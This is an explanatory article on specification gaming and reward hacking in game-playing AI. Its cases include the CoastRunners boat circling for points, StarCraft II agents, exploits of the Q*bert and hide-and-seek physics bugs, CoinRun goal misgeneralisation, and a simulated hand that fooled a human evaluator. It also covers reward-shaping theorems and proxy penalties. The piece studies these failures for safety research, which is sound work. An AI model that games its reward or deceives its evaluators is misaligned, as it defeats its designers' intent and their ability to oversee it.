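# Specification gaming and exploitable shortcuts in game-playing AI

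## What counts as gaming a game

Game-playing programs often win or score highly in ways that nobody designed and few people would call good play. One program steers a racing boat in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. Another beats a rival with a trick that would fail against almost any other opponent. Such cases go back at least to the early 1980s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now call many of them specification gaming. The subject matters to game developers, who want opponents worth playing against, and to AI safety researchers, who use games as small, inexpensive settings for observing what happens when a program optimises a badly stated objective.

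### Agent, policy, reward and proxy

Chess will do for the vocabulary. An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it; here it sees the board and picks a legal move. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, whether a programmer wrote that rule or the program learned it. The reward is the number that a learning agent tries to maximise. The natural rewards for chess, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from such numbers), are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent maximises the return, which for a game that ends at time $T$ is in the simplest case a sum:

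$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

With these rewards the sum is just the result of the game.

The drawback is that the agent gets no feedback until the last move. A designer may want to reward something that happens sooner, for example by giving one point per captured piece. Captures are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal the designer cares about. Strong players do capture pieces, so captures and wins usually go together. But an agent that takes nine pieces and loses now gets a return of 9, while one that takes two and wins gets 2, so training will favour the loser. Sutton and Barto warn against this reward and advise using rewards to specify what the agent should achieve, never how to achieve it.

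### The definition

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The piece-grabbing chess agent fits this definition. The essay's own example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is hard, so the agent collected the reward by flipping the red block over, which left the bottom face on top. A better specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, but a designer can easily forget one such condition.

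Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly to include the reward, the training environment and assumptions that the designer never wrote down, such as the assumption that a simulator has no bugs. An agent that exploits a programming error in a game therefore counts as gaming the specification, even if the scoring rule is sensible.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation. Bad play alone therefore does not count. Many papers call the same thing "reward hacking", though some keep that term for exploits that arise during training. Gaming can still be hard to distinguish from incompetence. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna says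 that telling gaming from a lack of ability in language models takes a judgement call. When a model that has learned to predict the next word states a falsehood, it could be either.

### Beating the score and beating the opponent

The chess agent went wrong because of its reward. Something different happens when the reward is fine and the opponent is weak.

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, works through the case of tic-tac-toe. A skilled player never loses this game, so the example assumes an opponent who sometimes errs, and the problem is to build a player that finds the errors. The classical method, minimax, picks each move on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. A minimax player never enters a position from which it could lose, even if this particular opponent blunders there every single time. The learning player makes no such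 assumption. It keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every position, starts the undecided positions at 0.5, and plays many games. Most of the time it moves to the position with the highest estimate, and after each such move it shifts the estimate for the earlier position $S_t$ a little towards the estimate for the later one:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

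Here $\alpha$ is a small positive fraction that sets the speed of learning. If $\alpha$ shrinks properly over time and the opponent never changes, the estimates converge to the true chances of winning and the moves become the best ones against that opponent. Against a short-sighted opponent, these moves will include traps several moves deep and may include moves that a sound opponent would punish.

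Whether this counts as gaming depends on why the designer chose that opponent. If the designer wanted to beat this one player, the program did what was intended. If the designer wanted a program that plays tic-tac-toe well and used this player because it was handy, the win rate against it was a proxy, and the program raised the proxy without reaching the goal. In that case, opponent exploitation, meaning a win through a weakness peculiar to one opponent, is also specification gaming. The tic-tac-toe program and the chess agent both optimise against something fixed (a rival's habits, a scoring formula) that stood in for something broader.

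The tic-tac-toe agent exploits a weak opponent, so its traps stop working against a better one. The chess agent goes on grabbing pieces even against a better opponent because it is still rewarded for capturing them, so the reward has to change. People also judge the two differently. Playing to an opponent's weaknesses is a normal part of chess and poker, and nobody calls it a malfunction.

Krakovna's well-known catalogue of specification gaming includes exploits of both flawed scoring and weak opponents. In a saved copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the boat that circles for points appears in the same table as a football agent that plays alone against a goalkeeper. The agent kicks the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper has to throw it back in, which gives the agent a clear shot. The football agent's score correctly rewards goals, and the weakness it exploits is in the goalkeeper's play.

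One case is hard to classify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entrant developed its player by simulated evolution, keeping and varying the networks that won. The player came to open with a move extremely far from everything else. Rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. This is opponent exploitation, because a program with better memory management would have survived, but it is also specification gaming, because the point of the contest was presumably to play tic-tac-toe. It is unclear whether the move broke a rule. Lehman and colleagues call it invalid, but an infinite board includes squares that far away.

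### Real-time strategy games

Much of the evidence on opponent exploitation comes from real-time strategy games, above all StarCraft, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment whose best-known version, Brood War, appeared in 1998. Each player sends workers to gather resources, spends the resources on buildings, and uses the buildings to develop technology and train an army to destroy the other side. Both players act at the same time rather than in turns, which *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) lists among the main contrasts with chess and Go. Resources spent on a new base cannot be spent on soldiers, and *TorchCraft* (2016) describes this choice between economy, technology and army as the crux of strategy throughout the game. A "fog of war" hides enemy units unless a friendly unit is close enough to see them, so players must send scouts to learn their opponent's plans.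 Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012) note in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* that a scout cannot do other work meanwhile and that the enemy will resist it. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes a one-against-one match in the sequel, StarCraft II, as a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) with partly hidden information. If a program always makes the same guess about what it cannot see, its opponents can therefore learn that pattern.

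### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that on move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in such a strange position that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

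Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Surprise doesn't separate the two, since both surprised people. Rarity isn't a sign of gaming either, because DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance for Move 37 and for Move 78 in the fourth game, which helped Lee Sedol win and which admirers named "God's Touch". A gamed solution doesn't have to break the rules, as flipping the block broke no rule of the task. It doesn't have to be easy either. Flipping the block was easier than stacking it, but a very good learning algorithm can also find loopholes more intricate than any a poorer one would reach. The remaining test is what the designer wanted, and we can't learn that from the moves or the score.

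AlphaGo's move 37 was clearly legitimate, because DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win at Go under the ordinary rules and the move helped it do so. Most cases are easy to classify once somebody has settled the intention, but they are harder when nobody has. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent that learned to make a key reappear in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, apparently through a flaw in the emulator (the software that runs the old game on a modern computer). A note beside the entry adds that the game's makers may have intended the key to come back. If they did, the agent's behaviour counts as good play.

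Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure also depends on the developer's goal. Researchers who develop learning algorithms use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given number, and Krakovna and colleagues argue that for this purpose a loophole is unimportant or even a good sign. For someone who wants Lego blocks stacked, it is a failure of reward design, since the algorithm did its job. A better algorithm can produce a worse result, because a mediocre one that never discovers the flip may come closer to stacking the blocks, so rewards need more careful design as algorithms improve. A high score reached through a loophole is good evidence of an algorithm's ability to optimise but poor evidence of its skill at the game.

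### What the catalogues can show

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started her list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 with about 30 entries, most of them from older lists, and invited readers to send in more. By April 2020 it had around 60. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reports over 70, which appears to be the latest published count. The saved copy has 62 entries, about two dozen of them from games. Most cite a paper or a technical write-up. One cites only a tweet by the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its rear, and another cites only a comment in a web forum.

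Lehman and colleagues gathered their collection separately, by writing to digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes, and made the contributors co-authors. Only some of the anecdotes concern gaming, and the rest describe results that were better than anyone expected or that happened to resemble biology. The two catalogues are not independent, because 14 of the 62 entries in the saved copy of the other catalogue trace back to Lehman and colleagues.

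A single well-documented case proves that a particular kind of reward can fail in a particular way, and such lists show how varied these failures are. They also weaken the usual reply that the designer should simply have closed the loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers and stood still. To close this loophole, Krcah then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some creatures now grew a long pole with a heavy head, toppled over, and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored almost ten times better without any jumping.

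We can't calculate a rate of gaming from these lists, because nobody counted the runs in which an agent could have gamed its objective and did not. Seventy cases are compatible with a rate of one run in ten or one in a million. The selection of cases is also biased in both directions. People volunteer the funny cases and leave out the runs where an agent learned what was intended. But as Lehman and colleagues observe, researchers by convention report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one they ran, so many gamed runs are never published. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and diversity of their stories that surprises are common in their field. They may well be right, since they work in the field, but the stories alone don't establish it, and they themselves suggest a survey of practitioners. The length of Krakovna's list isn't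 evidence of a trend either. It grew by perhaps a dozen entries between 2020 and 2023, which probably reflects how many people filled in the submission form.

Hadshar is about right in concluding that there is strong evidence AI systems will game their specifications to some degree, that most of the clear examples come from toy environments, and that it is still unclear how serious the problem could become. Researchers have since begun to measure how often language models do this by running them many times on the same tasks and recording the share of runs that use an unintended shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did so in eight settings, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does so in 21 games.

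## Scores that can be raised without playing as intended

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a racing boat that circles for points and never finishes the race. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a web game about a boat race. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that agents with high scores would also finish the race, so it put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward.

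The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

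As a hypothetical example, suppose the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each and takes 90 seconds, so a boat that hits them all earns 2,000 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 5 seconds, so in 90 seconds it completes 18 circles and earns 18 × 300 = 5,400 points. It scores 60 points a second, compared with about 22 for the boat on the course.

The designer could add a bonus $B$ for crossing the finish line. If a run lasts 90 seconds, finishing scores more than circling when $2{,}000 + B > 5{,}400$, so the bonus has to exceed 3,400 points. That is no longer enough if a run can last 180 seconds and ends early when the boat finishes. The best plan is then to circle for 90 seconds and race afterwards, which scores $5{,}400 + 2{,}000 + B$, while going straight to the finish scores only $2{,}000 + B$. A bigger bonus doesn't help, because the boat gets it either way.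 The boat will hurry only if it loses more points for each second of delay than the 60 it could earn in the lagoon.

OpenAI also suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course. Another remedy was to have people rate the agent's runs, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the point of a race. None of these remedies is safe from gaming, since a person's rating is also a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand but learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator.

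### Two rewards for StarCraft II

An alternative to rewarding points is to reward only the result of the match. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tried both kinds of reward in *StarCraft II*. They trained agents on full one-against-one matches against the game's easiest built-in opponent, a scripted bot. Both sides played the Terrans, one of the game's factions, and a match still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie. The researchers tried three neural network designs and ran each one 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps a run.

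One reward, given only at the end of the game, was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues call this the real reward that they care about. The other was the score that Blizzard shows to players after a match. It adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings, including those still under construction. Mining raises the score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Training a soldier leaves it unchanged, because the soldier adds as much to the score as the spent resources take away. The agents received the change in this score at every step.

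None of the agents learned to win a single game, whether they were trained on the game's outcome or on Blizzard's score. The most successful agent trained on the outcome lifted its Terran buildings off the ground and flew them out of range. The easy opponent then had trouble destroying everything within 30 minutes, so the agent avoided constant losses by getting ties. Most agents trained on Blizzard's score kept their first workers mining and built nothing more.

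Flying the buildings is a sensible response to the outcome reward, because a tie is worth more than a loss and the agent had found no way to win. The miners' behaviour is harder to classify, because their reward was a flawed proxy and they also lacked the ability to maximise it. They collected points and ignored the war, which looks like specification gaming, but they were bad at collecting points. More workers would have mined faster. In a smaller test that rewarded only resources gathered in a limited time, the best kind of network averaged 3,978, compared with 7,566 for a top-level human player, and it was the only kind that learned to increase its income by building workers.

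An agent that never wins never receives the outcome reward of +1, so it can't learn from that reward what winning involves. A StarCraft match takes thousands of actions, and random play will almost never win, even against an easy opponent. Blizzard's score gives constant feedback, but it measures something other than winning. Designers would like to keep the outcome as the goal and add intermediate rewards that guide the agent toward it.

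### Shaping rewards

Shaping rewards are extra rewards that hint at how to reach a goal, and they go wrong easily. In the standard example, a designer wants a football robot to score goals and adds a small reward for touching the ball. The robot learns to stand beside the ball and vibrate, because each new contact earns the reward again. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits this example to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) point out that the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for a goal, and that it is hard to balance the two by adjusting their sizes.

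An agent riding a simulated bicycle failed in a similar way in 1998. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point. An agent that can go on forever therefore scores more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

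The remedy in Klassen's example is to take 3 points away for each step back. A forward step then pays 2 and a backward step costs 4, so shuttling loses 2 points each time, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

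$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Over a game of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

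The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that follows it, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the end term is zero, the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so it shifts all returns by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Suppose the football robot's potential is 1 when it touches the ball and 0 when it doesn't. The robot then gains reward when it makes contact and loses it when it breaks contact, so vibrating against the ball earns no extra reward overall.

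To remove the end term in a game that ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added. If the final potential were not zero, an agent could gain reward by ending the game in a state with a high potential. For a game that never ends, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, requires $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, so that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. For the case without discounting, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach the end.

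Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, a designer who knows nothing more about the game can't rule out that it makes a worse policy optimal. Parr notes that the bonus will change the best policy in some task. That task may not be the designer's own game, and many improvised bonuses probably do no harm.

### Learning with a safe bonus

The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent still has to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on small grid maps in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026). Their agent starts in one corner, sees only the squares around it and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A line with a single opening crosses the map. The line is a wall on one kind of map and lava on the other, and stepping into the lava ends the game with no reward.

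At first, the agent received a reward for every move that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away. It did not learn the task in any of 20 runs, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every game. As in the bicycle example, the agent could collect rewards repeatedly without reaching the goal. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever yields about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to the value of reaching the goal.

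Khabibullaev and Dandekar then used the same straight-line distance as a potential. The final success rate rose from zero with the naive bonus to 97% on the wall maps and 61% on the lava maps. Agents without any bonus reached 100% and 76%, so this potential gave no clear benefit over leaving the reward alone. On the lava maps, where the straight line points into the lava, a potential based on the shortest path through the opening did help, and success reached 93%.

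Agents trained with straight-line shaping also died more often early on. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of games on the lava maps ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. This happened because final states, including lava, have zero potential. In this design the potential is −1 at the start and rises towards 0 at the goal, so an agent that steps into lava halfway along the route jumps from −0.5 to 0 and receives a reward of about 0.5. The best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12. Over a whole game the shaping rewards add up to the same total however the game ends, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent at the start of training hasn't learned that.

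The tic-tac-toe player that fills in a table of estimated values helps explain shaping. According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for common table-based methods, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of at zero. The potential is a first guess about which states are good. If the guess is bad, the player eventually corrects it with experience, but this may take a while.

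### What shaping can do for the boat

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. If that is right, the designer could use the theorem to fix the reward in two ways. One is to reward the boat for finishing and use its progress along the course as the potential, so that circling the lagoon gains and loses the same amount. The other is to keep the targets and set a potential of 100 for each one that is down, so that the boat gains 100 points when it knocks a target over and loses them when the target comes back.

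In OpenAI's account, though, the score from the targets was the whole reward, and it included nothing for finishing. The best policy under that reward is to circle, and the theorem implies that shaping preserves it. In the invented example, a potential for progress changes the value of racing and the value of circling by the same amount, so the gap of 3,400 points remains. If the designer instead drops the score and keeps only the potential, every policy has the same return, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Shaping can help only if the underlying reward already includes finishing.

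Blizzard's score failed for the same reason. The reward in the StarCraft experiment was the change in score from one step to the next, which has the form $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with the score as the potential and no discounting. These rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so agents could not accumulate reward by repeating a cycle of states. But the theorem only covers a bonus added to the outcome reward, whereas here the score replaced the outcome, and the researchers did not set it to zero at the end of the match. The agents were therefore trained to finish with a high score, and winning did not directly affect their reward.

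A cruder fix for the boat is to award points for each target only once. The lagoon is then worth 300 points and the course 2,000, so an agent maximizing its score has to travel the course. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which route is best. If the course had a dead-end channel with ten targets, the boat would enter it for the extra 1,000 points, even if the detour made it lose the race.

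### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

OpenAI had some reason to assume that a player's score in CoastRunners would reflect progress in the race, because among people who are trying to win, a boat that has hit many targets has usually come a long way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition is meant to exclude two kinds of case. One is an agent that maximises the opposite of the true goal. It will do terribly, but it hasn't hacked a proxy, because the number it maximises was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. The other is an agent that ends up slightly short of perfect.

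Their definition handles both with a reference policy (they call it the base policy), which stands for the behaviour that the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. Let $R$ be the true reward, which nobody can write down, and $\tilde R$ the proxy. For the proxy to count as reasonable, the two must have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did:

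$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed, since faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps of a highway. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

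The boat fits the definition if the reference is human racing. The StarCraft miners fit it if the reference is a competent human player, since they did worse than one, but they may not if the reference is an agent that presses buttons at random, because such an agent loses too. Whether a case counts as reward hacking therefore depends on a choice of reference that the designer may never have made explicitly. This drawback seems acceptable because earlier definitions had worse problems. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a definition of an "unhackable" proxy that turned out to admit only rescaled copies of the true reward.

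The definition also suggests a treatment. A hacking policy gets its high scores in situations that hardly ever occur under the reference policy, where nobody has checked that the proxy still tracks the goal. So the designer can subtract a penalty for straying into them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

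where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy strays. It compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies, and it is zero if they behave identically. The result holds only for policies that never do anything the reference policy would never do.

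In an invented case, the correlation is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1.8 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the true reward must have risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations. If the same gain required a larger departure, with $\chi^2 = 16$, the penalty is 2.4 and the bound is −0.75, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the true reward improved, though it may have.

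Laidlaw and colleagues tried this penalty in five settings: the traffic simulator, simulations of pandemic restrictions and of insulin doses for diabetics, a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences, and a small grid game about watering tomatoes. In the tomato game, the proxy gave the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

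| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, while adding the penalty did better. In traffic and insulin, the penalised policy achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a tenth. These results somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose it that way.

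The usual penalty for chatbots compares the choices that two policies make in the same situation. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give only slightly less insulin each time and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on choices alone failed to produce a policy that beat the reference policy there. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in the situations that the policies reach, which include this drift.

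In games, a penalty for unusual behaviour discourages inventive play as well as exploits. Human racers rarely drive in circles in a lagoon, but human Go players also rarely make moves like AlphaGo's move 37. Staying close to a reference policy therefore suits a designer who wants a reliable improvement on what people already do, but not one who hopes to discover a new way to play.

### CoinRun

The examples so far involved faulty rewards, but an agent can also learn the wrong thing from a correct one. Researchers built CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. This reward is correct if the designer wants the agent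 to fetch coins.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

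An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, while a baseline that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only come from being better at staying alive.

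The CoinRun agent needs different training levels, unlike the boat, which needed a different reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, however, a little variety was not enough. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within the top right corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

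It also helps if the designer can anticipate the confusion. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected keys and received a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents usually gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. A designer who had only watched the training games would have had little reason to expect this.

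Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so the designers of these levels arguably specified the task badly. But once the coin moves, the CoinRun agent fails by the stated measure as well as the intended one, so it isn't gaming its objective in the ordinary sense. Its failure is also easier to detect, because a designer who tests the agent on new levels will see the reward drop, whereas the boat's score stays high as long as it keeps circling.

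## Errors in the game program

Some agents score well because the game program itself contains errors. In CoastRunners the reward was bad, and in CoinRun the set of levels was too narrow, but both games ran as their makers intended. A designer reasons from an informal description of the game, in which the hiders hide somewhere in the arena and a level ends when the player has finished it. The agent gets only the observations and rewards that the code produces, and training strengthens whatever actions the code rewards. If the code allows something that the description rules out, the agent can find it during training.

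*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes researcher Jakob Foerster's account of early experiments in which learning agents commanded small squads in StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw the squads run out of the area in which the agents could control them. The game then handed the units to StarCraft's built-in AI, which fought well. The researchers had assumed that the agents would command the units throughout, but the code ensured this only inside the area. They fixed the error by changing what happened at the boundary. A program can also exploit errors in an opponent's software. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a distant move crashed rival programs.

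### Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colours, and moves on to the next level when all of them have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that needs nothing from a game except the final score. Each round starts from one neural network, whose roughly 1.7 million adjustable numbers form a long list $\theta_t$. The program makes 798 copies, adds different random noise $\epsilon$ to each, and has every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the network towards the best 50:

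$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and get smaller down the ranking. The top copy gets a weight of about 8%, compared with 2% if all 50 counted equally. A copy that happens to get a huge score therefore shifts the next network toward itself, no matter how it earned the points.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents this way, each for ten hours on 400 processors. One of them completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, but the game did not go on to the second level, and the agent collected close to a million points before the time limit. The other two agents averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why the game behaves like this.

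The researchers noticed the bug by watching the agent play. The exploit did not always work, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. At that rate, someone who watched five games would have had about a one in five chance of seeing nothing unusual.

The researchers also saw an agent jump off the pyramid when an enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and the agent then repeated the jump. No code seems to have failed, so this case resembles the boat circling in its lagoon. Fixing the blinking platforms would not stop this behavior. A designer would have to change how many points the enemy is worth.

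### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps, which agents could grab or lock in place. At each step the hiders received 1 point if all were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation.

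At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building forts out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a fort and climb in. After 10 million more games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that none of this surprised the researchers, who suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn.

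After about 380 million games, however, the seekers started to surf. A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' fort. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation applied this force even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent holding the box it stood on moved the box too. Surfing is the only one of the six strategies that depends on faulty physics. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their fort. The researchers had not foreseen this defence either, but it uses only moves they had deliberately put into the game.

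The agents also found errors that are not among the six stages. Hiders forced ramps through the wall by pushing them into the arena's corner at an angle, which put them out of the seekers' reach. Seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle shot up into the air, according to the technology site Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings. Before the researchers penalised agents for leaving the play area, some hiders ran away with a box forever. Packt Hub describes this as rare, while Dharna and colleagues write that hiders always won this way in the first versions, which had no outer walls. Both may be right, since the behaviour depended on the arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and rooms from the main version and trained one hider against one seeker, progress stopped after two stages and the hider ran off with a box as a shield.

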